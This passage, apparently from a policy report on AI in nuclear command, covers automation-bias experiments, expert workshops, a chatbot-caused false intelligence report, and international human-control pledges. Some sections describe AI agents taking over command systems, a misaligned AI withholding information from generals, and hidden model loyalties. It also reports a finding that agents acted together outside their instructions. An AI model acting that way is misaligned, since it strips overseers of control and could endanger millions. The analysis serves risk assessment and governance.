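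*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports a much larger experiment that used soldiers and a more realistic task. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that the military uses to recommend targets, and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when human intelligence officers recommended it than when AI did, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no automation bias, but warns against relying too much on a single study.

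A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, wondered whether soldiers act differently when researchers are watching. Press reports had described Israeli operators taking as little as 20 seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about the speed, and that the approvals reflected how much uncertainty commanders had decided to accept. If so, careful operators would not have helped much, because commanders had already set the standard.

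### Is approval a check at all?

These experiments give some reason for optimism about a *human in the loop*, a rule that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. The cadets rejected 92% of the wrong advice, which is a real check. But they formed their own opinion before hearing the AI's, and they could see the aircraft for themselves. An officer in a nuclear command center might first learn of an attack from an AI's assessment, and would then have neither advantage.

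The AI's past record also affects how readily people question it. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Soviet satellite system was new when Petrov doubted its warning. A system that had been right for ten years would be harder to doubt, but its first serious mistake could be just as dangerous.

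People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the American warship *USS Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its answer.

Even a careful reviewer can't make up for a large increase in the number of decisions. Shereshevsky compares a human team that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI that finds 50 a day. Suppose 5% of each set are mistakes and reviewers let 8% of the mistakes through, roughly the cadets' rate. The human team would wrongly approve one target every two or three years, while the AI's reviewers would approve about 73 a year. Shereshevsky worries even more about the lawful strikes, since armies have often held back simply because they couldn't attack everything.

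Because nuclear decisions are rare, the number of decisions is less of a problem than what the decision-maker gets to see. War on the Rocks (2026), a website on military affairs, argues that AI can narrow the options "long before a commander is aware a choice has been made." In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several targets and picks the wrong one because the AI ranked it first. If the AI has already removed the right target, paying closer attention to the list won't help. IAPS similarly calls it a "flawed presumption" that such tools preserve human judgment merely because a person carries out the final step.

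The West Point experiment couldn't test for errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors may matter most in an AI-controlled government, because a misaligned AI would not need to persuade a general to approve a coup if it could keep the general from hearing about one. A general with separate sources of information could still notice, so approval works best as a check when approvers don't depend on the AI for all their information.

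Requiring a person's approval is an even weaker check on a human ruler. The participants in these experiments had no reason to fear refusing. In a dictatorship, the person at the screen may know that an order is wrong and approve it anyway, because the ruler chose someone who would.

### Thirty-two interviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, interviewed 32 people for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The report calls them leading experts but doesn't explain how the team chose them. They include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the director of a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They also include NTI's own chief executive and vice chair, and an investor who helped pay for the report.

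The team asked six questions, covering risks, opportunities, neglected issues and what governments should do. From the answers, it identified three risks: new weaknesses in nuclear forces, new ways for a nuclear war to start, and easier access to nuclear weapons for other states and terrorists. It also identified three opportunities: more reliable warning, stronger deterrence and better arms control. The report says it is not a consensus document, and it uses words such as "several" and "multiple" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether five people or 25 held a given view.

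In the most useful interviews, people described ways a leader could lose control of a decision while still formally making it. One interviewee pointed out that a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing instantly, so a president might assume that experienced staff had thought it through. Others worried that enemies could feed the president false information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information." An enemy could also use data from phones and social media to identify the people who operate nuclear weapons, then distract, deceive or blackmail many of them at once.

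Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a human in the loop necessary but not enough. For early warning, they suggest having several different AI models vote, so that one model's error would not cause a false alarm unless the others shared it.

The study deliberately focused on how enemies could use new technology and set aside how AI might come to control nuclear weapons. The absence of AI takeover from its three risks is therefore no evidence that the interviewees thought it unlikely.

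### Two roundtables

The Federation of American Scientists, which supports arms control, held a one-day workshop in Washington in February 2025 and another a year later. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded both. About 30 people from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy attended the first. More than 60 people from those fields and from AI companies attended the second.

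According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the first group largely agreed that AI is useful for maintenance and logistics, where the stakes are low and people can check its results. They saw the greatest danger in planning, targeting and advice to leaders, where there is little real data and little time to check the results.

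They disagreed about whether AI would give leaders more time to decide. Some thought faster analysis would leave a president more minutes to think, but others thought it would encourage everyone to move faster and use up the time saved. They also disagreed about who would trust AI most. Some expected older national leaders to be wary of it, while others said leaders are often keener on AI than the people who work under them.

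Some participants feared that autonomous AI agents could take over the nuclear command system, and discussed isolating it from other networks. Someone also suggested that an AI agent might take over to prevent a launch. Most people would welcome that if the launch was a mistake, but the AI would still have the final say over the weapons.

The second workshop, which the federation described in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), divided possible uses of AI into eight categories, from weapons research to directing the forces. Participants again considered it extremely risky to use AI for advice on nuclear decisions. One panelist argued that delay can be a safeguard, because slow human diplomacy gives both sides time to step back. Participants also wanted the government to test people and AI working together, since testing a model alone doesn't show whether its users will catch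 its mistakes.

Participants at the two workshops differed on the use of AI for early warning. Those in 2025 listed it among the lower-stakes uses, at least for older, rule-based AI that combines sensor data. Those in 2026 noted that using AI to combine early-warning data could make an accidental war more likely. The difference may be due to the type of AI they had in mind or to the change in who attended. The 2026 participants reached no overall conclusion on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous.

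These groups are useful for finding risks that outsiders would miss, because some of their members have worked inside the systems they discuss. Their agreement is weaker evidence of how large those risks are, because organizations that work to reduce nuclear danger chose whom to invite. People who think the danger is small are also less likely to make a career of studying it.

Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey of 85 experts from around the world by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt. A large majority thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of unintended nuclear escalation. The finding doesn't include a probability, and the experts responded before ChatGPT existed.

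## AI in nuclear and military command today

Armed forces already use AI heavily in conventional war, but there is much less public evidence of it in nuclear command. In 2024, defense analysts Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

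AI can cause a crisis between nuclear powers without being part of nuclear command. In the spring of 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship.

### Inside US nuclear command

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) is a primer that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, wrote for a workshop in April 2025 and published that September. It describes the AI in these systems as "narrow," meaning that developers built each program for one kind of task, such as recognizing a pattern, and the program can't apply what it has learned to another. Much of this AI follows fixed rules and is far older than chatbots. The primer deliberately excludes more general AI, so it covers what nuclear command uses now but says little about what a much more capable system would do there.

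Early warning is the part of nuclear command that has been automated the longest. Rule-based software detects a missile launch in the sensor data, calculates where the missile is going, and sends the result to people who check it. The same data always produce the same answer, so engineers can test the software thoroughly and explain what it did. Language models are much less predictable, as their inconsistent advice in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark showed.

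The US-Canadian warning command in Colorado also uses a program called Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to stay in separate systems, so nobody could see it all together. Mishra and Reiner take their description from a 2021 news article, and the program may have changed since.

Merging data helps operators notice things they would otherwise miss, but it could weaken the safeguard of comparing satellite data with radar. If one program combined both before anyone saw them separately, a fault in that program could make it look as if satellites and radar had independently detected a missile that didn't exist. There is no public evidence that Pathfinder has replaced the comparison.

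On communications, Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Mishra and Reiner describe software that learns from past breakdowns to predict when equipment will fail and alerts operators to anything unusual. Most of these uses are harmless, but security software that could block a suspicious message by itself might block a genuine order. Whoever controlled it could also cut off a president's communications, as the KGB cut off Gorbachev's in 1991. Governments keep secret whether their software can block messages or only alert a person.

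The evidence that militaries use AI for intelligence and planning comes from conventional war. Scharre and Depp say the Pentagon used AI for both in Iran. The agencies that study Russian and Chinese forces serve both nuclear and conventional commanders, so AI-assisted analysis has very likely reached people who work on nuclear plans. It is less certain whether AI helps write those plans.

Strategic Command has been fairly open about wanting AI for decision support. In 2025 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told Congress that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making." He asked for data scientists and spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests most of the adoption was still to come. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly.

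Cotton also promised a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. This is stricter than promising that a person will give the launch order, because "informing" also covers preparing what the president sees. But an analyst who pastes a chatbot's conclusion into a briefing would, in a sense, satisfy the human-in-the-loop requirement.

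### What outsiders know about China and Russia

SIPRI (2026) reports that AI enhances China's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance. Those functions serve the whole of China's armed forces, so it is hard to tell from this how much AI the nuclear missile force uses. SIPRI had to rely partly on technical journals, news stories and industry reports because official positions are unclear.

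AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI project proposals. None was for AI in nuclear decisions. That makes a large, open program unlikely, but the military probably wouldn't publish requests for its most secret work. The finding also doesn't cover AI that assesses warnings or guards warheads, which could matter just as much to someone trying to take control of the weapons.

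Chinese researchers write more freely about American AI. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers worry that the United States could use AI to find and strike China's nuclear missiles. The review is evidence of their fears, not of what China has built. But if Horowitz is right that states are more tempted to automate when they doubt their second-strike capability, those fears are a reason to expect more AI in Chinese nuclear command later.

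Russia is the hardest of the three to judge. SIPRI's survey covers China, India and the United States, but not Russia. The Soviet Perimeter system shows that Moscow has been willing to automate part of a launch, but that system followed fixed rules. Claims that Russia now uses modern AI in nuclear command are largely inferred from that history and from Russia's interest in weapons such as the Poseidon torpedo.

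The case that Russia uses AI in the weapons themselves is somewhat stronger. AI Frontiers names the Avangard, a nuclear glider that maneuvers on its way to the target, as one of several weapons with AI-enabled navigation and control. It predicts that such weapons will cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, because sensors will detect them only when they are much closer.

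That probably overstates the effect for a glider launched on a long-range missile, since infrared satellites would still detect the heat of the rocket's engines. But the glider could delay confirmation by ground radar, and a president might then have to decide based on the satellite data alone.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN reported on September 18, 2026, citing four people familiar with the episode, that the claim was a chatbot's mistake (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

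An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

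This second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. An answer in a chat window looks like something a person should check, but the same answer in the usual format of an intelligence report looked as if trained people had already checked it.

The report circulated within the military, which began planning to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper," in CNN's words as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says the analyst found the error, but CNN's wording attributes the discovery to the officials. CNN couldn't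 establish what the ship was carrying.

Many outlets repeated the story, but all of them rely on CNN's anonymous sources. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions. One source said the report "almost started a war," a claim that is hard to assess. Boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting, but the boarding party would have found out fairly quickly that the cargo was something else. A missile strike based on the same false report would have left no chance to check the cargo first.

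*CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes social media users who suspected the US military of blaming AI for its poor analysis. They pointed out that American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion, without using AI chatbots. They are right that people chose to believe this report and pass it on. But AI let one analyst produce a convincing false report with little effort, and a great many analysts now have chatbots.

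People made all the decisions in this incident, but the officers planning the operation apparently didn't know that a chatbot was behind it, so they had no reason to consider how far they trusted AI. Shanahan had warned a year earlier that AI in ordinary intelligence work could influence nuclear decisions in this way. The incident was an accident, but a plotter could do the same thing deliberately. Anyone who secretly controlled the chatbot could have sent armed troops toward that ship without having any authority over them.

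The officials caught the error because they still had access to the intelligence behind the report and time to examine it. A president with ten minutes to respond to a missile warning would be much less likely to do the same.

### Ten thousand targets in four weeks

After CNN's report, three Democratic senators asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to examine two reported AI failures, the ship incident and a strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike, on February 28, the first day of the war, killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, notes that a US investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, according to officials who spoke to the New York Times.

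Klare also reports that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data at Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) cautions that the material they released doesn't independently establish either failure. An old map could have misled human planners too, so the main question is why nobody caught the mistake.

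The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the US military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Commanders reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether they used an optional further vetting step. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping that step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

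The speed at which AI produced targets is a weak excuse for not checking them. According to AI Frontiers, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about 360 a day. If one person needed half an hour to check a target carefully, each day's targets would take 180 hours, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. Having three people check each target separately would take fewer than 70 people. The first day was probably much busier than average, but planners can prepare for that. A military that can fly thousands of strike missions can staff these checks if its leaders insist on them.

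Pentagon leaders have been pushing to adopt AI quickly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level, and Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers." The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in the fall that a month after the strategy's release, the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

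CNN also found that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying what the tools produce. Using different tools makes it harder for a plotter or a single flaw to affect the whole force. The military could keep that variety and still adopt a common rule for checking, such as requiring every intelligence report to state which of its conclusions came from AI. That rule might have stopped the ship report before any planes took off.

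### Who controls the model

When a military depends on a company's AI, its commanders and the company each have some control over what the AI does. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government refused any restrictions on its use of Claude. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that by March 3, three days after the Iran war began, President Trump had told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

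The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The California court found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, the appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon made under a different law. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

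The security risk that persuaded the appeals court's majority was Anthropic's influence over its own models. That concern is reasonable, and it applies to every supplier. A company that could change a model after an army had come to rely on it might disable the model in wartime or give it a hidden loyalty. A company that accepts any military use of its AI still trains the model, and a chief executive planning a coup would have every reason to accept the military's terms.

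The government could deal with the security risk by holding its own copy of the model, testing it independently and preventing the supplier from altering it. It could do all of this and still accept limits on how it uses the model. By refusing those limits, it was also protecting its freedom to decide what the AI is for.

Anthropic's two limits covered autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, both of which would be very useful in an AI-enabled coup, though neither limit was about nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and mass surveillance could find its organizers. The limits would therefore have made rule through AI somewhat harder.

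A company's veto is still an odd safeguard for a democracy. Voters can't remove Anthropic's leaders, who could change the limits or might one day be the plotters themselves. Congress could write similar limits into law, and a court could then enforce them against both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Until it does, other AI companies may decide not to ask for restrictions, having seen what can happen to a supplier that asks.

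### Would any leader hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is ever likely to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Leaders couldn't trust such an AI unless it could resist false data fed to it by enemies, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there has never been a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed sides to train it on. It also cites law and public promises as obstacles.

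The political part of the argument is stronger. Launching nuclear weapons would be the most important decision of a leader's life, and national leaders are usually confident in their own judgment. An elected leader who proposed letting a machine decide would face a public outcry. AI Frontiers cites a finding that only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time."

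It adds that armed forces have little need for AI in nuclear war. In conventional war, AI helps them find a small target in changing surroundings, destroy it and confirm that it has been destroyed. Nuclear weapons destroy wide areas and are meant for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance.

This is a good argument against a formal handover, and the available evidence fits it. Strategic Command wants AI to assist people, and China's published requests show no interest in having AI decide. The Soviet leaders who built Perimeter feared they could be dead within minutes, but even they kept officers in the bunker to make the final choice.

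The argument is weakest for systems like Perimeter, because leaders who trust their own judgment and don't want to give up a decision may still want a machine to act after they have been killed. The more they fear a surprise attack, the more of the process they may be willing to automate beforehand. The lack of training data may not reassure them for long, since no general has experience of a war between two nuclear-armed sides in which nuclear weapons were used.

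The haystack comparison also leaves out submarines and truck-mounted missiles, which move and are the most important weapons for a second strike. The Chinese researchers in the New York Times review worry that AI might find them. A country that wanted to destroy these weapons would have a strong military reason to use AI in nuclear targeting.

The argument is much weaker against gradual dependence. AI Frontiers is probably right that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment, but they form that judgment from briefings. The ship incident shows how a chatbot's conclusion can enter a briefing without anyone above the analyst noticing. A leader's self-confidence does not protect against this, and may lead them to act on a false report faster. Public distrust of AI doesn't help much either, because people can only distrust AI when they know they are reading its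 work.

AI Frontiers reports that fake AI-generated images and video have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and its main conclusion is that AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. It treats this as a danger of miscalculation. But if false information can lead a leader into a bad decision, someone who controls that leader's information can cause such decisions deliberately and keep doing so for years.

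A leader's refusal to delegate would also not protect against AI systems that took control without permission. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR, which tests AI systems independently of their makers, found that AI agents had acted together outside their instructions. This is evidence that AI systems could come to rule without a human plotting it.

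The argument has little bearing on the risk of a coup, because a person who seizes power wants to keep the important decisions. AI Frontiers finds it reassuring that China's leaders want machines that follow the orders of one man, who is both head of the party and the only person with authority to launch its nuclear weapons. That does make a Chinese AI less likely to start a war by itself, but it also comes close to describing rule through AI. If the leader replaced the guards, drivers and missile crews with obedient machines and still made every launch decision himself, he would not have delegated anything.

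## What states have pledged about AI and nuclear weapons

Most official pledges about AI and nuclear weapons require little more than that a human control the weapons. A ruler who automated everything except the final decision could truthfully say that a human controls them. Governments wrote the pledges to keep a machine from starting a war, and the pledges don't address who might be giving the machine its orders.

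### What Biden and Xi agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Each government published its own summary of the meeting. The two governments signed no treaty, defined no terms and arranged no inspections, so a later leader of either country could drop the commitment without breaking any law.

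The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could assess a missile warning, draft the options, recommend one and assemble the launch message. As long as the president or the chairman approved the launch, either government could claim to have kept its pledge.

The promise was also easy to make, since neither leader is likely to have wanted to leave that choice to a machine. It still has some value because it is short and clear, and it would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system as well as a modern AI.

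Britain and France have made a wider pledge, to keep human "control and involvement" in every action that is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The United States joined them in this wording in a 2022 paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has also made the narrower pledge, which is the only one China has made.

The word "informing" means the pledge also covers the briefings that shape a leader's choice, as it does in General Cotton's similar promise for Strategic Command. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical" and how much human "involvement" is enough.

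The United States, Britain, France and China have about half of the world's nuclear warheads. In May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to match the Western pledge, and China partly did so six months later. The most prominent international text on the subject, from the UN General Assembly in 2025, cites pledges from these four states but none from Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Those five may have spoken in favor of human control elsewhere, and the lack of a cited pledge doesn't show that they want automatic launches.

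### What US law requires

The United States has also put a version of the principle into law. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how the weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

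The Lima pledge would allow a president to replace every missile crew with software, which would remove people who could refuse an order to launch. Section 1638 seems to protect a role for people further down the chain of command, since it covers those who carry out the decision as well as the president who makes it.

However, it is a statement of policy worded with "should." It creates no offense and doesn't cover AI that advises the president. A stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have banned federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control." It did not become law. A spending ban would have been easier to enforce, because auditors can trace money and officials can be punished for misusing it, but it would still have covered only machines acting alone.

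### Resolution 80/23

Mexico brought the issue to the General Assembly in 2025, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the first co-sponsors. On December 1, the Assembly adopted the resulting text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), usually known as resolution 80/23.

The Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This demand is much wider than the Lima pledge because it covers the whole system. The Assembly also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that command systems with AI will never "autonomously initiate decisions" about nuclear use, and to tell other countries how they put those policies into practice.

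The demand is not legally binding, and reporting is voluntary and "without prejudice to national security," so a government can withhold whatever it likes. Mexico's delegate introduced the draft and stressed that it would cost nothing and create no new mechanism, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025).

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. About 61% of the UN's 193 members voted in favor, and none of those supporters has nuclear weapons. Six nuclear states voted no, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, collected most of the reasons in the table, but Russia's come from its own speech.

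| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Premature; nuclear states should discuss it first; no agreed meaning of "AI" or "human control" |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in their speeches before the committee vote |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear states' reasons |
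| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose |
| India | Abstained | None in its speech before the committee vote |

The United States, Britain and France voted against a resolution that cited their own promises with approval. Their stated reason has some basis, because the resolution mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it might make warning systems more accurate or protect them from hackers.

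But that complaint alone didn't require a no vote, since Switzerland shared it and voted yes. Japan abstained over the balance between risks and opportunities. Both explained their votes in *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (UN Transcripts, 2025). Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back."

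RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even through a non-binding text. Britain and France neither opposed a companion resolution about military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5, nor abstained on it. This fits RSIS's explanation and suggests that their objection was to discussing nuclear command in this forum.

The United States opposed both UN resolutions. It had supported a similar one on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

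Russia's objection about definitions is correct, though it also suits a state that prefers no rules. Switzerland, which supported the text, likewise said it doesn't take into account what human control involves for nuclear weapons in particular.

The votes are weak evidence of how likely any of these states is to automate a launch. A government can be determined to keep humans in charge and still refuse to let 118 other governments tell it to. The votes are better evidence about inspection, since states that won't accept a voluntary request for information are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their command systems soon.

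### Meetings without the nuclear states

The companion resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI. The United States did not attend. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure, and participants did not reach consensus on what to do, though many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that South Korea's ambassador asked states to use the following months to prepare proposals for the General Assembly. Resolution 80/23 had already put AI in nuclear command on the agenda for the Assembly's autumn session.

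On December 4, 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in nuclear command systems. The Associated Press reported in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, the first to review the treaty since it took effect in 2021 (95.5 WSB, 2026).

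The parties have given up nuclear weapons, so their declaration was a request to countries that did not attend. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. She cited a new inquiry into the veterans of Britain's nuclear tests and a wider French law on compensation for test victims. Both concern past harm, which a government can address without giving up any control over its weapons.

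### Human control by whom?

None of these texts restricts which human may have control. A president who had staged an AI-enabled coup, dismissed the courts and replaced the army with robots would still be a human making the decision. The British and French pledge refers to "sovereign decisions," which would include those made by a successful usurper.

The General Assembly came closest to addressing the problem when it expressed concern about "unauthorized use." That phrase would cover a plotter who tried to launch a missile before taking over the government, but not after that, because the plotter's orders would then be authorized.

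The pledges do more to guard against rule by AI, because an AI system that openly ordered a launch would violate all of them. But if the AI acted through a compliant minister, outsiders could not prove that it had violated any of them.

Official use of AI for advice has moved faster than the pledges. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and help interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark that July in a speech to Nobel laureates, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), and argued that the speed of AI could undermine human oversight of nuclear plans as well as decisions. The command's work includes much besides launch decisions, so the remark doesn't show that it has broken a promise, only that a government can adopt a lot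 of AI without breaking one.

The General Assembly did acknowledge the danger, warning of "induced distortions in decision-making environments." But the warning is in the preamble and includes no request for action.

None of these texts provides for verification either, and it would be hard to add. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors couldn't confirm human control in the same way, because a government could demonstrate a launch system that waits for a person and install different software the next morning. Showing foreign inspectors the code might also reveal how to attack the system.

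Physical arrangements are easier to check. If a state keeps its warheads in a depot 50 kilometers from its missiles, satellites may see the trucks that bring them together. The distance also protects against bad software, since no program can launch a warhead that isn't on a missile. But a state that fears a disarming strike will be reluctant to store its weapons this way, and the protection against software would weaken if robots could eventually drive the trucks.

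### Independent reviews

A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent, periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident or without authority. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the UN, led one for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defense act for fiscal year 2022.

Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to carry out fail-safe reviews that consider AI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, Williams argues that debate about keeping a human in the loop leaves out AI used in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, which can affect how leaders interpret a warning. The people who build advanced AI and the people who run nuclear operations mostly don't understand each other's fields.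 A review would bring both groups together and give them access to the real system.

This is the most practical of the proposals because a country can do it alone, without a treaty or an agreed definition of AI, and without telling its enemies what it finds. Reviewers with a broad enough mandate might also have asked how a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo could become a formal intelligence report.

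The same secrecy would give foreign governments little reason to trust the result, though, because the government would choose the reviewers, clear them to see secrets and decide what to publish. Williams also acknowledges that AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave as their designers intended and that testing can confirm this.

Reviewers could also miss most versions of a model. If they reviewed it every five years and its supplier updated it every month, they would examine one version in 60. They would do better to examine the rules for approving updates and check that the system could still work with the AI switched off.

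A fail-safe review also assumes that the leadership is legitimate. It could strengthen integrity of command and containment, two of the safeguards that militaries might borrow from nuclear practice, but it would probably not address soundness of command. Reviewers would be doing their job well if they made it harder for anyone except the president to use the weapons, but that change would also help a president who was planning a coup.

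### Defining human control

Other proposals would define "human control." In November 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* called for security agreements to turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards." *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) urged nuclear states to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk AI models in these systems, while experts outside government worked on practical ways to assure human oversight.

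A useful definition would set requirements that an auditor could test. For example, it could require that the president's advisers see satellite and radar data that no AI has merged or filtered, and that every briefing mark which conclusions came from AI. It could also require regular exercises in which the AI is set up to give wrong answers, with a record of how often the staff catch them. Rules like these would cover the advice the president receives as well as the decision.

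Governments have serious reasons to resist detailed standards. If a state published a rule that its leader must take at least five minutes to decide, an enemy would know how much time it had. Detailed standards could expose weak points. A standard that suits American missiles on high alert might make little sense for Pakistan, which stores its warheads separately. The rules could go out of date within a year or two, and a state might satisfy a checklist even though its staff had stopped questioning the AI's advice.

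A treaty's definition of AI could leave large gaps in what it covers. RSIS uses "AI" for systems trained on large amounts of data, as distinct from those that follow rules written in advance. That distinction is sensible for researchers, but a treaty that adopted it would permit an automatic launch system built from rule-based software, such as Perimeter without the officers in the bunker. A treaty would be safer if it defined the role a human must play and applied that rule to any machine.

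A moratorium raises the same problem, since someone has to define which models are high-risk. States would also lose a benefit if AI can spot false alarms that people would miss. But a rule of "none of these models in this system" is simpler to audit than one of "enough human control," at least for a country's own inspectors.

### A second official's consent

The proposal most relevant to a dangerous ruler is older than modern AI. It would end the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike when nobody has yet used nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

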